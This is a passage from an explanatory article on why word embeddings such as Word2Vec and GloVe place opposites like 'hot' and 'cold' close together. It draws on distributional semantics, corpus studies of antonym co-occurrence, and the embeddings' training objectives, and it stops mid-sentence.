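# Why word embeddings place opposites close together, and whether text alone can teach opposition

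## Opposites, the distributional hypothesis and word vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer program. Programs such as Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) calculate these numbers from large collections of text, using only which words appear near each other, without any definitions. The numbers are coordinates, so each word is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Embeddings are also called word vectors because each one can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to that point. Words with related meanings end up close together, so *cat* lies near *dog*, and *hot* near *warm*. But *hot* also lies near *cold*, and *man* near *woman*, and such pairs are sometimes closer together than synonyms are.

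Word embeddings place *hot* close to *cold*, which seems wrong for words with opposite meanings. Whether this is a defect depends on what linguists claimed about context and meaning, and on what makes two words opposites.

### Two claims about context and meaning

Embeddings are based on the distributional hypothesis. Lenci and Sahlgren's *Distributional Semantics* states it as the claim that words with similar linguistic contexts have similar meanings. Boleda's (2026) encyclopedia article of the same title states it in the other direction, saying that similarity in meaning results in similarity of distribution, where a word's distribution is the whole range of contexts in which people use it. The direction matters because a program has only the contexts, so it has to infer similar meaning from similar use. That inference is less secure than the reverse, since words can have similar contexts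 for reasons other than similar meaning.

Most accounts trace the hypothesis to the American linguist Zellig Harris. Boleda credits his 1954 paper with making it explicit, while Lenci and Sahlgren hold that he never formulated it explicitly. In the passage they quote from that paper, Harris compares degrees of difference. If words A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, the distributions of A and B will often differ more as well. *Oculist* and *eye-doctor* appear in almost the same contexts, so they are synonyms. *Oculist* and *lawyer* share only some contexts, so they differ in meaning, roughly in proportion to the mismatch.

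Harris had made a different claim three years earlier, in a 1951 book quoted in *To the Limits of Distributional Semantics and Beyond* (Paperno, 2022). He wrote that any two morphemes (the smallest meaningful units of language) with different meanings "also differ somewhere in distribution", because one can occur in some environments where the other cannot. The claim doesn't specify how much they must differ, so two words could share 99 contexts out of 100 and still satisfy it through the remaining one.

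People often conflate two claims, that words with similar meanings have similar contexts and that words with different meanings have different contexts. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, notes that Harris wrote about differences whereas the modern hypothesis is about similarities, and sees no contradiction, since one is the reverse side of the other. That is reasonable for most pairs of words, but it obscures a distinction that matters for opposites. If the meanings of *hot* and *cold* are mostly similar, the first claim predicts that their contexts will be mostly similar too, while the second predicts that some context will tell them apart. Both can be true of the same pair. Harris also did not treat a shared environment as proof of a shared meaning. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, recall the example "bumped into a pole", which could describe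 a minor accident or a chance meeting with a Polish person.

Mickus, Constant and Paperno (2021), in *A Game Interface to Study Semantic Grounding in Text-Based Models*, tested with human players whether the second claim holds for every pair of words. Their online game blanks out a word in one, three or five sentences and asks the player which of two candidates belongs there. Over roughly 7,000 answers in five languages, players chose correctly about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did badly on some pairs, identifying the right word only twice in six attempts for *hyena* and *jackal*. Five sentences are very few, however, so a failure on *hyena* does not mean that a much larger body of text would also be insufficient. Players' correct answers also drew on their knowledge of the world as well as on the sentences. It remains in dispute whether a large body of text, with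 no outside knowledge, is enough to learn opposites.

The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote the line that textbooks often quote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Its original context was rather narrow. Firth was discussing the word *ass* in sentences such as "You silly ass!", and the company was *silly* and *you*, the words that habitually appear beside it. Firth called this collocation. *Cows* collocates with *milk* but *lionesses* does not, which already separates the two words in meaning. Firth also mentioned opposites in passing, noting that *light* has one set of contrasting collocations with *dark* and another with *heavy*.

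Firth studied which words occur next to each other, while Harris studied which words have the same neighbours. They also disagreed on what a context is. Brunila and LaViolette stress that Harris wanted to analyse language through the arrangement of its own elements, whereas Firth began from the "context of situation", which includes the speakers, the objects around them and what they are doing. A program that learns only from text has only Harris's kind of context, even if its developers quote Firth.

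### What makes two words opposites

*Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) draws on the linguist D. A. Cruse's observation that opposites tend to share many properties but differ noticeably along one dimension of meaning, which the paper calls the dimension of opposition. A giant and a dwarf both live, eat, walk and think, but they differ in height. For *hot* and *cold*, the dimension is temperature. *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model* (Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum, 2013) describes it as a line, with *hot* and *scorching* at or near the same place and *cold* at the far end.

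The dimension on which words are opposed depends more on their senses than on their spelling. Scheible and colleagues point out that when *hot* describes a person, its synonym is *attractive* and its opposite is *unattractive*, so the dimension is no longer temperature. People also cannot always say what the dimension is. Cruse's own awkward case is *city* and *farm*, which feel opposed although it is hard to say in what respect.

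This definition bears on the charge that opposites refute the distributional hypothesis, which the psychologists Walter Charles and George Miller made in 1991 on the ground that antonyms have very similar contexts but dissimilar meanings. Sahlgren rejects the claim about meaning, because "similar in meaning" is a broad notion that covers synonyms, antonyms and other relations, and the hypothesis was never meant to separate them. Scheible and colleagues reject the claim about contexts, arguing that the contexts of antonyms do differ if one looks at the right features. Sahlgren's answer defends Harris's claim about amounts, while Scheible and colleagues are in effect defending the claim that words with different meanings differ somewhere in their contexts. The two answers are compatible, and Sahlgren's seems hard to reject, since opposites by definition share most of their meaning.

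Opposites come in several kinds, which differ in what follows from denying one member of the pair.

- Gradable opposites, such as *hot* and *cold*, lie towards the two ends of a scale. One soup can be hotter than another, and a soup that is not hot need not be cold, since it may be lukewarm.
- Complementary opposites, such as *dead* and *alive*, divide a domain between them without remainder. Of an animal, "not dead" does imply "alive".
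- Converse opposites, such as *buy* and *sell*, describe one event from two sides. If Ann sells Ben a car, Ben buys a car from Ann, and both statements are true at once.

The labels are not fully settled. The documentation of Global WordNet, a project that connects dictionaries of this type across languages, classes *hot* and *cold* as gradable and describes converses as words for change or movement in opposite directions. Mohammad and colleagues instead use *hot* and *cold* to illustrate "disjoint" opposites, which leave a gap between them on the scale, and say there is no agreement on how many kinds of opposites exist. They also paid ordinary speakers to judge 1,556 pairs of words that a dictionary links as opposites, with about eight annotators per pair. Nearly all the annotators saw some contrast in nearly every pair, but the majority accepted only about two-thirds of the noun pairs as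 opposites, compared with 91% of the adjective pairs. Many pairs fitted more than one kind.

### Man, woman and grammatical gender

That dictionary was WordNet, a Princeton University database that groups English words by meaning and records the relations among them. Many researchers take their test pairs from it. Linguists in Cruse's tradition reserve "antonym" for gradable adjectives, but WordNet also applies it to nouns, verbs and adverbs, and does not distinguish antonyms from opposites. It lists *man* and *woman* as antonyms of each other and places both under *person*, with the glosses "a male person" and "a female person".

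*Man* and *woman* are not negations of each other, since "not a man" is also true of girls, animals and objects. By contrast, "not day" is about the best short paraphrase of *night*. Mohammad and colleagues include both kinds of pair by counting two words as opposites if each excludes the other and brings it to mind as its negation, or if the two differ saliently on one dimension. *Man* and *woman* meet the second criterion because both words refer to adult human beings but differ in sex.

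Antonymy also depends partly on habit. The WordNet glossary defines direct antonyms as pairs with an associative bond that results from "frequent co-occurrence". *Rise* and *fall* are antonyms, as are *ascend* and *descend*, but most people hesitate over *rise* and *descend*, even though their meanings are just as opposed. This kind of antonymy holds between particular words rather than between their meanings. Taking test pairs from WordNet therefore partly selects for words that people already tend to use together, which matters for a test of how words behave in text.

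The difference between *man* and *woman* recurs in *king* and *queen*, *uncle* and *aunt*, *actor* and *actress*. This gender contrast is a difference in what the words denote. Grammatical gender, however, sorts nouns into classes that determine the form of other words in the sentence. Firth describes it as spread across a sentence in languages such as Latin, Hindi and Swahili, where words traditionally are said to "agree". The German word for "spoon" is masculine and the word for "fork" is feminine, though neither object is male or female. English has the gender contrast but almost no gender agreement. In a language that has both, the articles and adjective endings around a noun vary with its class, so any method that records which words occur near each other will pick up grammatical gender along with the contrast between male and female.

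### From contexts to vectors

Counting direct co-occurrence measures how often two words appear near each other in a text. Counting shared contexts is different, because it measures how far the words found around one overlap with the words found around the other. Sahlgren uses older linguistic terms for this distinction. Words that combine, like *wolf* and *hungry* in "the wolf is hungry", have a syntagmatic relation, and words that could replace each other, like *hungry* and *thirsty* in the same sentence, have a paradigmatic one. *Good* and *bad* share contexts because both go with *news*, and they would do so even if no sentence contained both.

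This choice affects which words a model places close together. Sahlgren built both kinds of model from the same ten-million-word collection of school texts. The model that compared words by the passages they occurred in placed *cut* and *blade* near *knife*, along with Noni and Nimuk, a boy and a dog in a story about a knife. The model that compared words by their neighbours placed *hammer*, *shovel* and *pencil* near *knife*, words that could replace it in a sentence. *Spoon* appeared in both lists, so two words can both occur together and substitute for each other. Opposites can substitute for each other, and they also tend to occur together.

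The simplest way to turn shared contexts into vectors is to give each word a row of counts, one for each context word. Word2Vec and GloVe produce shorter rows by training, but the rows still reflect contexts. Both programs, like the related fastText, make static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. Boleda illustrates the drawback with *mouse*, whose single vector has to represent both the animal and the device. Similarly, *light* has only one vector, though it has two opposites, *heavy* and *dark*. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, also start with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, but they then compute a new one for each occurrence. These new vectors, called contextual embeddings, are different for *light* in "a light suitcase" and *light* in "a light room".

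The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, then divides by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The division removes the effect of length, so a rare word and a common one can still score 1 if their counts have the same proportions. A score of 0 means that the words share no contexts. A score of −1 means that the vectors point in opposite directions, but vectors of counts cannot score below 0 because counts are never negative. Trained vectors can have negative entries and negative cosines, but a score of −1 would still require every coordinate to be reversed. There is little reason to expect this of opposites, since they differ in only one respect.

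### A worked example

Suppose a small collection of text gives these counts for three words. The numbers are invented.

| | water | weather | drink | oven | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| cold | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| scorching | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For *hot* and *cold*, the products are 64, 36, 25, 0 and 0, which add up to 125. Each vector has length √141, so the cosine is 125/141, or 0.89. For *hot* and its near-synonym *scorching*, the products add up to 36 + 4 = 40 and the lengths are √141 and √37, so the cosine is 0.55, much lower than for the opposites.

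In this table, *hot* is closer to *cold* than to *scorching* because *hot* and *cold* go with the same everyday nouns. Anything that has a temperature can be either, whereas people speak of scorching weather but hardly ever of a scorching drink. *Scorching* and *hot* both describe high temperatures, but they differ in the range of things they describe, and here that difference affects the cosine more than the shared meaning does. The rarity of *scorching* is not a direct cause, since tripling its whole row would leave the cosine unchanged.

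The last two columns still contain the information that separates *hot* from *cold*. With only the *oven* and *ice* columns, *hot* becomes (4, 0), *cold* becomes (0, 4) and *scorching* becomes (1, 0). The cosine of *hot* with *cold* drops to 0, and that of *hot* with *scorching* rises to 1. The ordinary cosine also includes three columns that don't indicate which end of the scale a word is on. Two vectors can therefore lie close together even when the opposition between their words can be recovered from them. However, it is easy to choose the right columns when one already knows what the words mean.

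The calculation so far leaves out direct co-occurrence, because neither *hot* nor *cold* is among the five context words. If we add a column for each and the two words appear together three times, *hot* gets a 3 in the *cold* column and *cold* gets a 3 in the *hot* column. Because these entries are in different columns, the sum of products stays at 125, while the squared length of each vector grows to 150 and the cosine falls to 0.83. Appearing together therefore makes the vectors slightly less similar by itself. But a phrase like "hot and cold water" also gives both words *water* as a neighbour, which makes them more similar. The net effect depends on the sentences in which people use opposites together.

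## How opposite words are used in text

The sentences "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" both describe the water's temperature and differ only in the last word. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses them to explain why embedding models place *hot* close to *cold*. Schulte im Walde (2020), in *Distinguishing between paradigmatic semantic relations across word classes*, gives a similar example with verbs, "The boy/girl/person loves/hates the cat", in which *love* and *hate* have identical neighbours. But *boy*, *girl* and *person* also have identical neighbours, and *person* is just a more general word for the other two. Words that fill the same slot are probably alike in some way, but they may not be opposites.

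Opposites fit the same slot in a sentence and also describe the same dimension. Soup, weather and hands can be hot or cold because they have a temperature, but prime numbers can't be either. Paradis, Löhndorf and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic profiles of antonymic adjectives in discourse*, tested whether opposites describe the same kinds of things even when only one of them is present. They took 21 pairs of opposite adjectives from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of English. For each use, they recorded whether the adjective expressed a degree, its position relative to the noun, the kind of noun it described, and whether its sense was literal or figurative. Most adjectives resembled their opposites on these points. The categories are coarse ("concrete" against "abstract" nouns, for example), so a match does not prove that two adjectives describe the same nouns.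 But coarse categories also made it easy for an adjective to match an unrelated word, and most adjectives were still closest to their opposites.

There were exceptions. *Fast* often names a type of thing, as in *fast food*, while *slow* rarely does, and *soft* goes mostly with concrete nouns, while *hard* more often describes activities and abstractions. Such differences would help a program tell the words in each pair apart, but they have little to do with opposition. For example, a program can't learn from the phrase *fast food* whether *fast* or *slow* means the higher speed.

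### Two hypotheses about how people pair opposites

Psychologists came to the subject through word-association tests, in which a person hears a word and says the first word that comes to mind. The most common answer to *hot* is *cold*. In the early 1960s Susan Ervin-Tripp explained such answers with what was later called the substitutability hypothesis. It holds that a word in a sentence brings to mind other words that could replace it, and that after enough repetitions the words become linked. Opposites should come to mind especially easily, since it makes sense to call something hot mainly when it might have been cold.

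Charles and Miller (1989), in *Contexts of antonymous adjectives*, disputed this. Gries and Otani (2010), in *Behavioral profiles*, describe their method: they collected sentences containing one word and sentences containing the other, deleted the two words, shuffled the sentences and asked people to sort out which was which. People could easily tell the contexts of direct antonyms apart, so most sentences evidently did not suit both words equally well. Charles and Miller proposed the co-occurrence hypothesis instead, that people link opposites because they meet both in the same sentence relatively often. (Mohammad and colleagues credit Charles and Miller with both hypotheses, but the first was the one they argued against.)

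Embeddings can place opposites close together even though readers sort their contexts well, because the two tests measure different things. A reader given "She blew on the ___ soup" needs only one clue, and knows why people blow on soup. Cosine similarity depends on all the neighbouring words at once, and *soup* raises the similarity of *hot* and *cold* as much as *blew* lowers it. Paradis and colleagues call the dispute between the two hypotheses a non-issue, arguing that words sharing a dimension will both describe the same things and appear together. That seems right about texts, but it does not settle which of the two facts people learn from.

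### How similar the contexts are

Mohammad and colleagues measured how often opposites share contexts and how often they occur together in the British National Corpus. They took 1,358 contrasting pairs from WordNet, such as *agitation* and *calmness*. They then paired one word from each, such as *agitation*, with a synonym, here *ferment*, and with a random word about as frequent as its opposite. Because the same word appeared in all three sets of pairs, its frequency could not explain differences between them.

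They compared contexts using a similarity score that the computer scientist Dekang Lin published in 1998. They measured direct co-occurrence using pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts. Two words counted as co-occurring if both fell within a window of five words. A PMI of 0 means they co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which show how widely the scores in each set of pairs vary around their average.

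| Pairs | Similarity of contexts | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.064 (0.071) | 1.471 (2.255) |
| Synonyms | 0.056 (0.057) | 0.412 (1.110) |
| Random pairs | 0.036 (0.034) | 0.032 (0.236) |

Opposites had slightly more similar contexts than synonyms did. With so many pairs, the difference is statistically significant, but at 0.008 it is only about an eighth of the typical spread within either set. A score of 0.06 is therefore almost no evidence of whether a pair's members are opposites or synonyms. It is some evidence that they are related at all, since the random pairs averaged only 0.036.

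The PMI column separates the sets better, with opposites averaging more than three times the figure for synonyms. But the average word in the study had a higher PMI with 3,559 other words than with its opposite. Many of these were words on the same topic that neither contrasted with it nor meant the same thing. So although opposites often have a high PMI, it isn't much use for finding them. The set of opposites also included what WordNet calls indirect opposites, which are opposed only through a synonym, and these may have lowered the average. Charles and Miller counted how often four such pairs, including *powerful* and *weak*, occurred together, and found that they did so not substantially more often than chance would predict.

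### Opposites in the same sentence

Charles and Miller had counted only four pairs of direct antonyms. *Co-occurrences of Antonymous Adjectives and Their Contexts* (Justeson and Katz, 1991) extended the count to 35 pairs whose words people reliably give as responses to each other in association tests. Its main source was the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English, divided into 54,717 sentences. *Hot* occurs as an adjective in 119 of these sentences and *cold* in 136. If the two words occurred independently, the expected number of sentences with both would be 119 × 136 / 54,717, or about 0.3. Seven sentences contain both, nearly 24 times the expected number.

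Across all 35 pairs, opposites appeared in the same sentence 8.6 times as often as chance predicts. Thirty pairs shared a sentence at least once, compared with about nine expected by chance. About one in 15 sentences containing the rarer word of a pair also contained the other. The true rate is probably higher, because these counts include senses in which the words aren't opposites. For example, only one in 55 sentences with *tall* also had *short*, but *short* referred to height in just six sentences, one of which contained *tall*.

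Justeson and Katz then looked at how the words were arranged. They excluded 18 cases in which the two adjectives were not directly contrasted. In 63% of the remaining 219 joint appearances, the opposites stood in phrases that were otherwise identical, apart from omissions and pronouns, as in "There was good fortune and there was bad". The same was true of 7% of randomly chosen pairs of adjectives from the same sentence. Many of the other joint appearances were nearly as parallel, like "the hot sun or cold rain". So although most sentences with one opposite do not easily accept the other, sentences that contain both usually put them in matching positions. Justeson and Katz used this to join the two hypotheses, proposing that people learn to pair opposites from sentences in which one visibly replaces the other.

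Parallel phrases give opposites shared neighbours, which make their vectors more similar. In the invented table of counts for *hot* and *cold*, three joint appearances alone lowered the cosine from 0.89 to 0.83. If each one also gives both words *water* as a neighbour, the cosine returns to 0.88. If each adds *drink* as well, it reaches 0.90, slightly above its original value. In ordinary text, the joint appearances of opposites therefore probably do little to separate their vectors, and may draw them closer.

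### Do opposites differ from other related words?

Related words of all kinds tend to appear together, so a comparison with chance cannot show that this behaviour is unique to opposites. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, therefore compared opposites with word pairs related in several other ways. They used 17,718,403 sentences from the Corpus of Contemporary American English and took the word pairs from WordNet. Of the 383 pairs of opposites, 192 were adjectives, 97 nouns, 74 verbs and 20 adverbs. They grouped the different forms of a word, so *men* and *women* counted towards *man* and *woman*.

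Their measure of co-occurrence was the G-squared statistic. For a given pair, it sorts all sentences into four groups and compares the observed number in each group (O) with the number expected if the words were independent (E):

G² = 2 × Σ O ln(O / E)

Justeson and Katz's counts for *hot* and *cold* can serve as an example.

| Sentences with | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| both words | 7 | 0.3 |
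| only *hot* | 112 | 118.7 |
| only *cold* | 129 | 135.7 |
| neither | 54,469 | 54,462.3 |

The formula gives about 31.6. If the words were independent, a score above 6.6 would occur less than 1% of the time, and Cao and colleagues used 6.6 as their threshold for significance. Unlike PMI, G-squared gives little weight to a high ratio based on only one or two sentences.

The averages in the full collection were much larger. In the table, "general and specific" means pairs like *animal* and *dog*, and "whole and part" means pairs like *hand* and *finger*. WordNet defines these relations only for some parts of speech.

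| | Opposites | Synonyms | General and specific | Whole and part | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 11,144 | 628 | 406 | 1,819 | 19 |
| Verbs | 915 | 164 | 83 | – | 7 |
| Adjectives | 2,309 | 120 | – | – | 9 |
| Adverbs | 1,471 | 128 | – | – | 14 |

Opposites have the highest value in every row, and among adjectives their value is about 19 times that of synonyms. A plausible reason is that a writer who has called a house *large* gains little by adding that it is *big*, but needs both *large* and *small* to contrast two houses. At least 91% of the opposites in each part of speech co-occurred significantly, compared with 71% to 88% of the synonyms. But about a third of the unrelated noun pairs also passed this test, so in a collection of this size significance alone is weak evidence that two words are related.

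Two noun pairs, *man* and *woman* and *child* and *parent*, each scored above 100,000, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that such outliers may have inflated the noun average of 11,144. The lead of opposites does not depend on these pairs alone, because the lower and upper quartiles for opposites were also above those of every other relation. G-squared also grows with the amount of text. If all the counts for *hot* and *cold* were 324 times larger, to match the bigger collection, the score would rise from 31.6 to about 10,200 with no change in how strongly the words are associated. For the same reason, very common words can score very high, so the figure for *man* and *woman* reflects how often people write about men and women as well as how often they mention them together.

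Opposites also tended to come in a particular order. Cao and colleagues scored each sentence +1 if the more frequent word came first and −1 if it came second, then averaged the scores, setting a pair to zero if it showed no significant preference. Opposites averaged 0.13 for nouns, 0.11 for verbs and adjectives, and 0.29 for adverbs, while no other relation exceeded 0.05. A score of 0.13 means the more frequent word came first in only about 56% of sentences. Individual pairs can have a much more consistent order. In the Brown Corpus, *good* came before *bad* in all 16 sentences where Justeson and Katz found them together.

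Opposites also appeared closer together than synonyms did. Opposite nouns were 15 words apart on average, compared with 25 for synonymous nouns, and opposite adjectives were 14 words apart, compared with 17 for synonymous ones. These averages are well beyond the five-word window that Mohammad and colleagues used, so a program with a narrow window will miss many of the places where opposites appear together.

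These results are somewhat circular, because WordNet partly selects for opposites that people already use together. Cao and colleagues found that a word had on average one listed opposite, but between 1.7 and 6.7 partners in the other relations. They read this as a sign that convention ties opposites together as words, though it must also reflect how WordNet's editors chose to list them. The study is strong evidence about the familiar opposites that researchers usually test models on, but weaker evidence about opposition in general. It also did not separate the words' senses or examine the constructions in which they appeared together. Cao and colleagues suggest that frequent co-occurrence could help explain why language models are good at naming antonyms, which the models may do by a shortcut.

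### Phrases that mark a contrast

Opposites are especially common in some constructions. Jones, Murphy and colleagues (2007) chose seven of these in *Using web data to investigate antonym canonicity*. Four coordinate the two words ("whether X or Y", "either X or Y", "both X and Y" and "X and Y alike"), and the other three are "X versus Y", "from X to Y" and "between X and Y". "Rich and poor alike" covers a whole scale by naming its ends, "from X to Y" often describes a change, and "X versus Y" sets up a conflict.

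Jones and colleagues put an adjective in one position of each phrase and searched the web with Google for the words that filled the other. For *large*, *small* accounted for 78.76% of the words found. The results for *dull* were more scattered because it has several senses. Its most frequent partner was *bright*, with only 3.73%, followed by *dynamic*, *sharp* and *dazzling*. Nine of its ten most frequent partners contrasted with it, probably many more than would in a list of words that appear in similar contexts.

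The remaining one was *boring*, from sentences that called something "both dull and boring". *Both* and *and* can join descriptions that agree as easily as ones that conflict. Other errors were accidents of the source text. The third most common "opposite" of *rich* was *roach*, because of an album called *Rich versus Roach*. To filter out such cases, Jones and colleagues accepted a pair only if each word retrieved the other at least twice in at least ten of the fourteen search patterns (seven constructions with the gap in either position). *Bright* and *dull* passed. So did *open* and *laparoscopic*, which are opposed as types of surgery. An association test would probably miss this pair, since few people would think of *laparoscopic* if asked for the opposite of *open*.

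A more serious limit is that these patterns are rare. In the 100 million words of the British National Corpus, the fourteen patterns for *dull* produced only two results. Lin and colleagues had earlier used "from X to Y" and "either X or Y" to separate opposites from synonyms, but they tested the method on only 160 pairs, all of frequent words. Mohammad and colleagues rebuilt it with phrase counts from more than a trillion words of text and tested it on 790 practice questions for an American graduate admissions test. Each question asked which of five words contrasted most with a given word. The method scored 0.24, where guessing scores 0.20. The questions were hard for this method because they involved words like *adulterate*, whose best contrast was *purify*, and people seldom write "from adulterate to purify". Later researchers had more success with classifiers built on such constructions,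 but a construction provides evidence only for pairs that writers use in it.

Text thus contains two signals about opposites. Shared contexts obscure the opposition, because *hot* and *cold* describe the same things, while direct co-occurrence and contrastive phrases suggest it. The second signal is easy to lose in a table of counts. When *cold* appears beside *hot*, the count goes into a single column of *hot*'s row, and the cosine treats that column like any other. The models that Sahlgren compared each used one kind of information, but *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that language models learn from shared neighbours and direct co-occurrence together. For static embeddings, how much of the second signal remains depends on how training turns neighbouring words into vectors.

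## How Word2Vec and GloVe turn shared contexts into nearby vectors

Word2Vec starts with random vectors and adjusts them slightly for each pair of neighbouring words in the text, without storing a table of counts. Its most popular training method is skip-gram with negative sampling, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. The word vectors of *hot* and *cold* end up close together even though no step of this method compares them.

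### Training on real and random pairs

The program pairs each word in the text with every word in a window around it, for example five words on either side. From "she drank cold water" it pairs *cold* with *she*, *drank* and *water*. For each of these real pairs, it also draws k words at random, choosing frequent words more often, and pairs them with *cold*. These random pairs, such as *cold* with *parliament*, are called negative samples. The model is trained to give real pairs a high probability and random pairs a low one.

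Every word has two vectors. The word vector **w** represents it when it is in the middle of the window, and the context vector **c** represents it when it is a neighbour of some other word. The model's probability that a pair is real depends only on the product of the two:

P(real) = σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

A product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a product of 3 gives 0.95 and a product of −3 gives 0.05. For one real pair and its k random contexts c₁ to c_k, training tries to increase this sum:

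log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · c₁) + … + log σ(−w · c_k)

For a real pair, each step moves the word vector a little towards the context vector, in proportion to 1 − σ(w · c), so the step is larger when the model gives the pair a low probability. For a random pair, each step moves the word vector away from the context vector, in proportion to σ(w · c).

Every "hot water" in the text therefore moves the word vector of *hot* towards the context vector of *water*, and every "cold water" moves the word vector of *cold* towards it too. *Soup*, *weather* and *drink* have the same effect on both words. A phrase like "hot oven" moves only *hot*, but such phrases are a minority, so the two word vectors end up near each other.

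### What the products converge to

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where these steps would stop. Consider a single word and a single context. The text contains #(w,c) real examples of the pair. Random sampling adds about k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| false ones, where #(w) and #(c) are the numbers of pairs containing each word and |D| is the number of all pairs. Writing x for the product w · c, the pushes towards and away from the context vector balance when

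#(w,c) · σ(−x) = k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| · σ(x)

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals e^x, this gives

e^x = #(w,c) · |D| / (k · #(w) · #(c))

The right-hand side, apart from k, is the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence, whose logarithm is the PMI. So at the optimum

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

The model's best probability for a pair is the proportion of that pair's examples that are real. In the Brown Corpus, *hot* and *cold* shared a sentence nearly 24 times as often as expected by chance. If the same ratio held within Word2Vec's window and k were 5, there would be 24 real examples for every 5 false ones. The probability would settle at about 0.83 and the product at log 24 − log 5, or about 1.6.

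This equation relates a word vector to a context vector, whereas the puzzle about opposites concerns two word vectors. Levy and Goldberg remark that they know of no formal proof that training gives similar words similar vectors. The ideal case is easy to work out from their equation, however. Writing it once for *hot* and once for *cold*, with the same context c, and subtracting removes log k:

(w_hot − w_cold) · c = log [ P(c | hot) / P(c | cold) ]

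Here P(c | hot) is the probability that a neighbour of *hot* is the word c. If *water* is equally likely beside *hot* and *cold*, the ratio P(water | hot) / P(water | cold) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so *water* doesn't separate their vectors. Only context words that are more likely beside one than the other separate them. If every context word were equally likely beside both, and the context vectors covered every direction of the space, the vectors for *hot* and *cold* would be identical.

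The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every PMI value. With fewer, training can only approximate those values, and it fits frequent pairs better than rare ones. On English Wikipedia with k = 5, Levy and Goldberg found that Word2Vec's objective was 39% away from its best possible value at 100 dimensions, 36% at 500 and 7% at 1,000. Most published embeddings have a few hundred dimensions, so for them the equation is an approximation.

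### GloVe's objective

GloVe counts first and trains afterwards. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, built a table whose entry X_ij records how often word j occurs near word i, normally within ten words on either side. A neighbour at distance d adds 1/d to the count, so adjacent words matter most. Training then looks for the vectors that minimise

J = Σ f(X_ij) · (w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j − log X_ij)²

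The program learns a number b_i for each word and b_j for each context, which account for how common the words are. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise, so a pair with a count of 1 gets about 3% of the weight of a pair with a count of 100.

This is close to what Word2Vec does. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) point out in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that if b_i and b_j were fixed at the logarithms of the words' own counts, GloVe would be fitting almost the same PMI table, shifted by a constant. GloVe learns b_i and b_j instead, which gives it slightly more freedom.

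Pennington and colleagues used *ice* and *steam* to motivate GloVe's design. The two words name the same substance in different physical states, much as *hot* and *cold* describe different points on the same scale. They calculated how likely four other words were to occur near each of the two in a collection of six billion words.

| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability near *ice* | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
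| Probability near *steam* | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

The ratio is far from 1 only for *solid* and *gas*. *Water*, which is related to both *ice* and *steam*, and *fashion*, which is related to neither, hardly distinguish the two. But *water* is 16 times as common near *ice* as *solid* is. The logarithm in the objective reduces that imbalance without removing it, and most of the vocabulary is probably like *fashion*, about equally unlikely near both words. The vectors for *ice* and *steam* therefore differ along a few directions and are similar along the rest.

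GloVe and Word2Vec treat pairs of words that never occur together differently. GloVe skips every zero in its table as missing data, and Pennington and colleagues report that zeros make up 75% to 95% of the entries. In the invented counts for *hot* and *cold*, GloVe would skip two of the four entries that separated the words, because *hot* never occurred near *ice* and *cold* never occurred near *oven*. Word2Vec includes such pairs in its random samples and pushes their products down. The difference probably matters little for words as common as *hot* and *cold*, because almost every plausible neighbour appears at least once in billions of words, but it could matter more for rare opposites.

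The original GloVe vectors date from 2014. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes replacements trained on newer text. One set uses 11.9 billion words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia and news reports, and the other uses part of Dolma, a larger collection that contains web pages, books and scholarly articles. The new text changes the counts, but there is little reason to expect opposites to move apart, because their closeness comes from the method and from the way people use them.

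### What happens to direct co-occurrence

People who use Word2Vec normally keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors. How often *hot* and *cold* appear together determines the product of *hot*'s word vector and *cold*'s context vector, which can't be computed from the word vectors alone. But joint appearances also affect the word vectors during training. In the invented table of counts, they made *hot* and *cold* slightly less similar because the entries went into two separate columns. Word2Vec uses context vectors instead of columns, and *hot* and *cold* have similar context vectors because they occur near the same words. Training moves *hot*'s word vector towards *cold*'s context vector, and *cold*'s word vector towards *hot*'s context vector, so both move in nearly the same direction. Joint appearances therefore probably bring the word vectors closer together, if they change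 the distance at all.

Training also discards constructions that mark a contrast, such as "from hot to cold", because both programs treat the window as an unordered collection of words. They reduce the phrase to separate pairs such as *hot–from*, *hot–to* and *hot–cold*. Word2Vec can also randomly delete very frequent words before it forms the windows. With the usual setting, a word that makes up 1% of a text loses about 97% of its occurrences. *From*, *to*, *either* and *or* are common enough to lose most of theirs, which brings the opposites they connected closer together in the text.

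GloVe's published vectors are the sums of each word's two vectors. Pennington and colleagues chose the sum to reduce noise and report a small improvement from it. Levy and colleagues showed that it also changes what cosine similarity measures. For two words x and y, the product of the sums has four parts:

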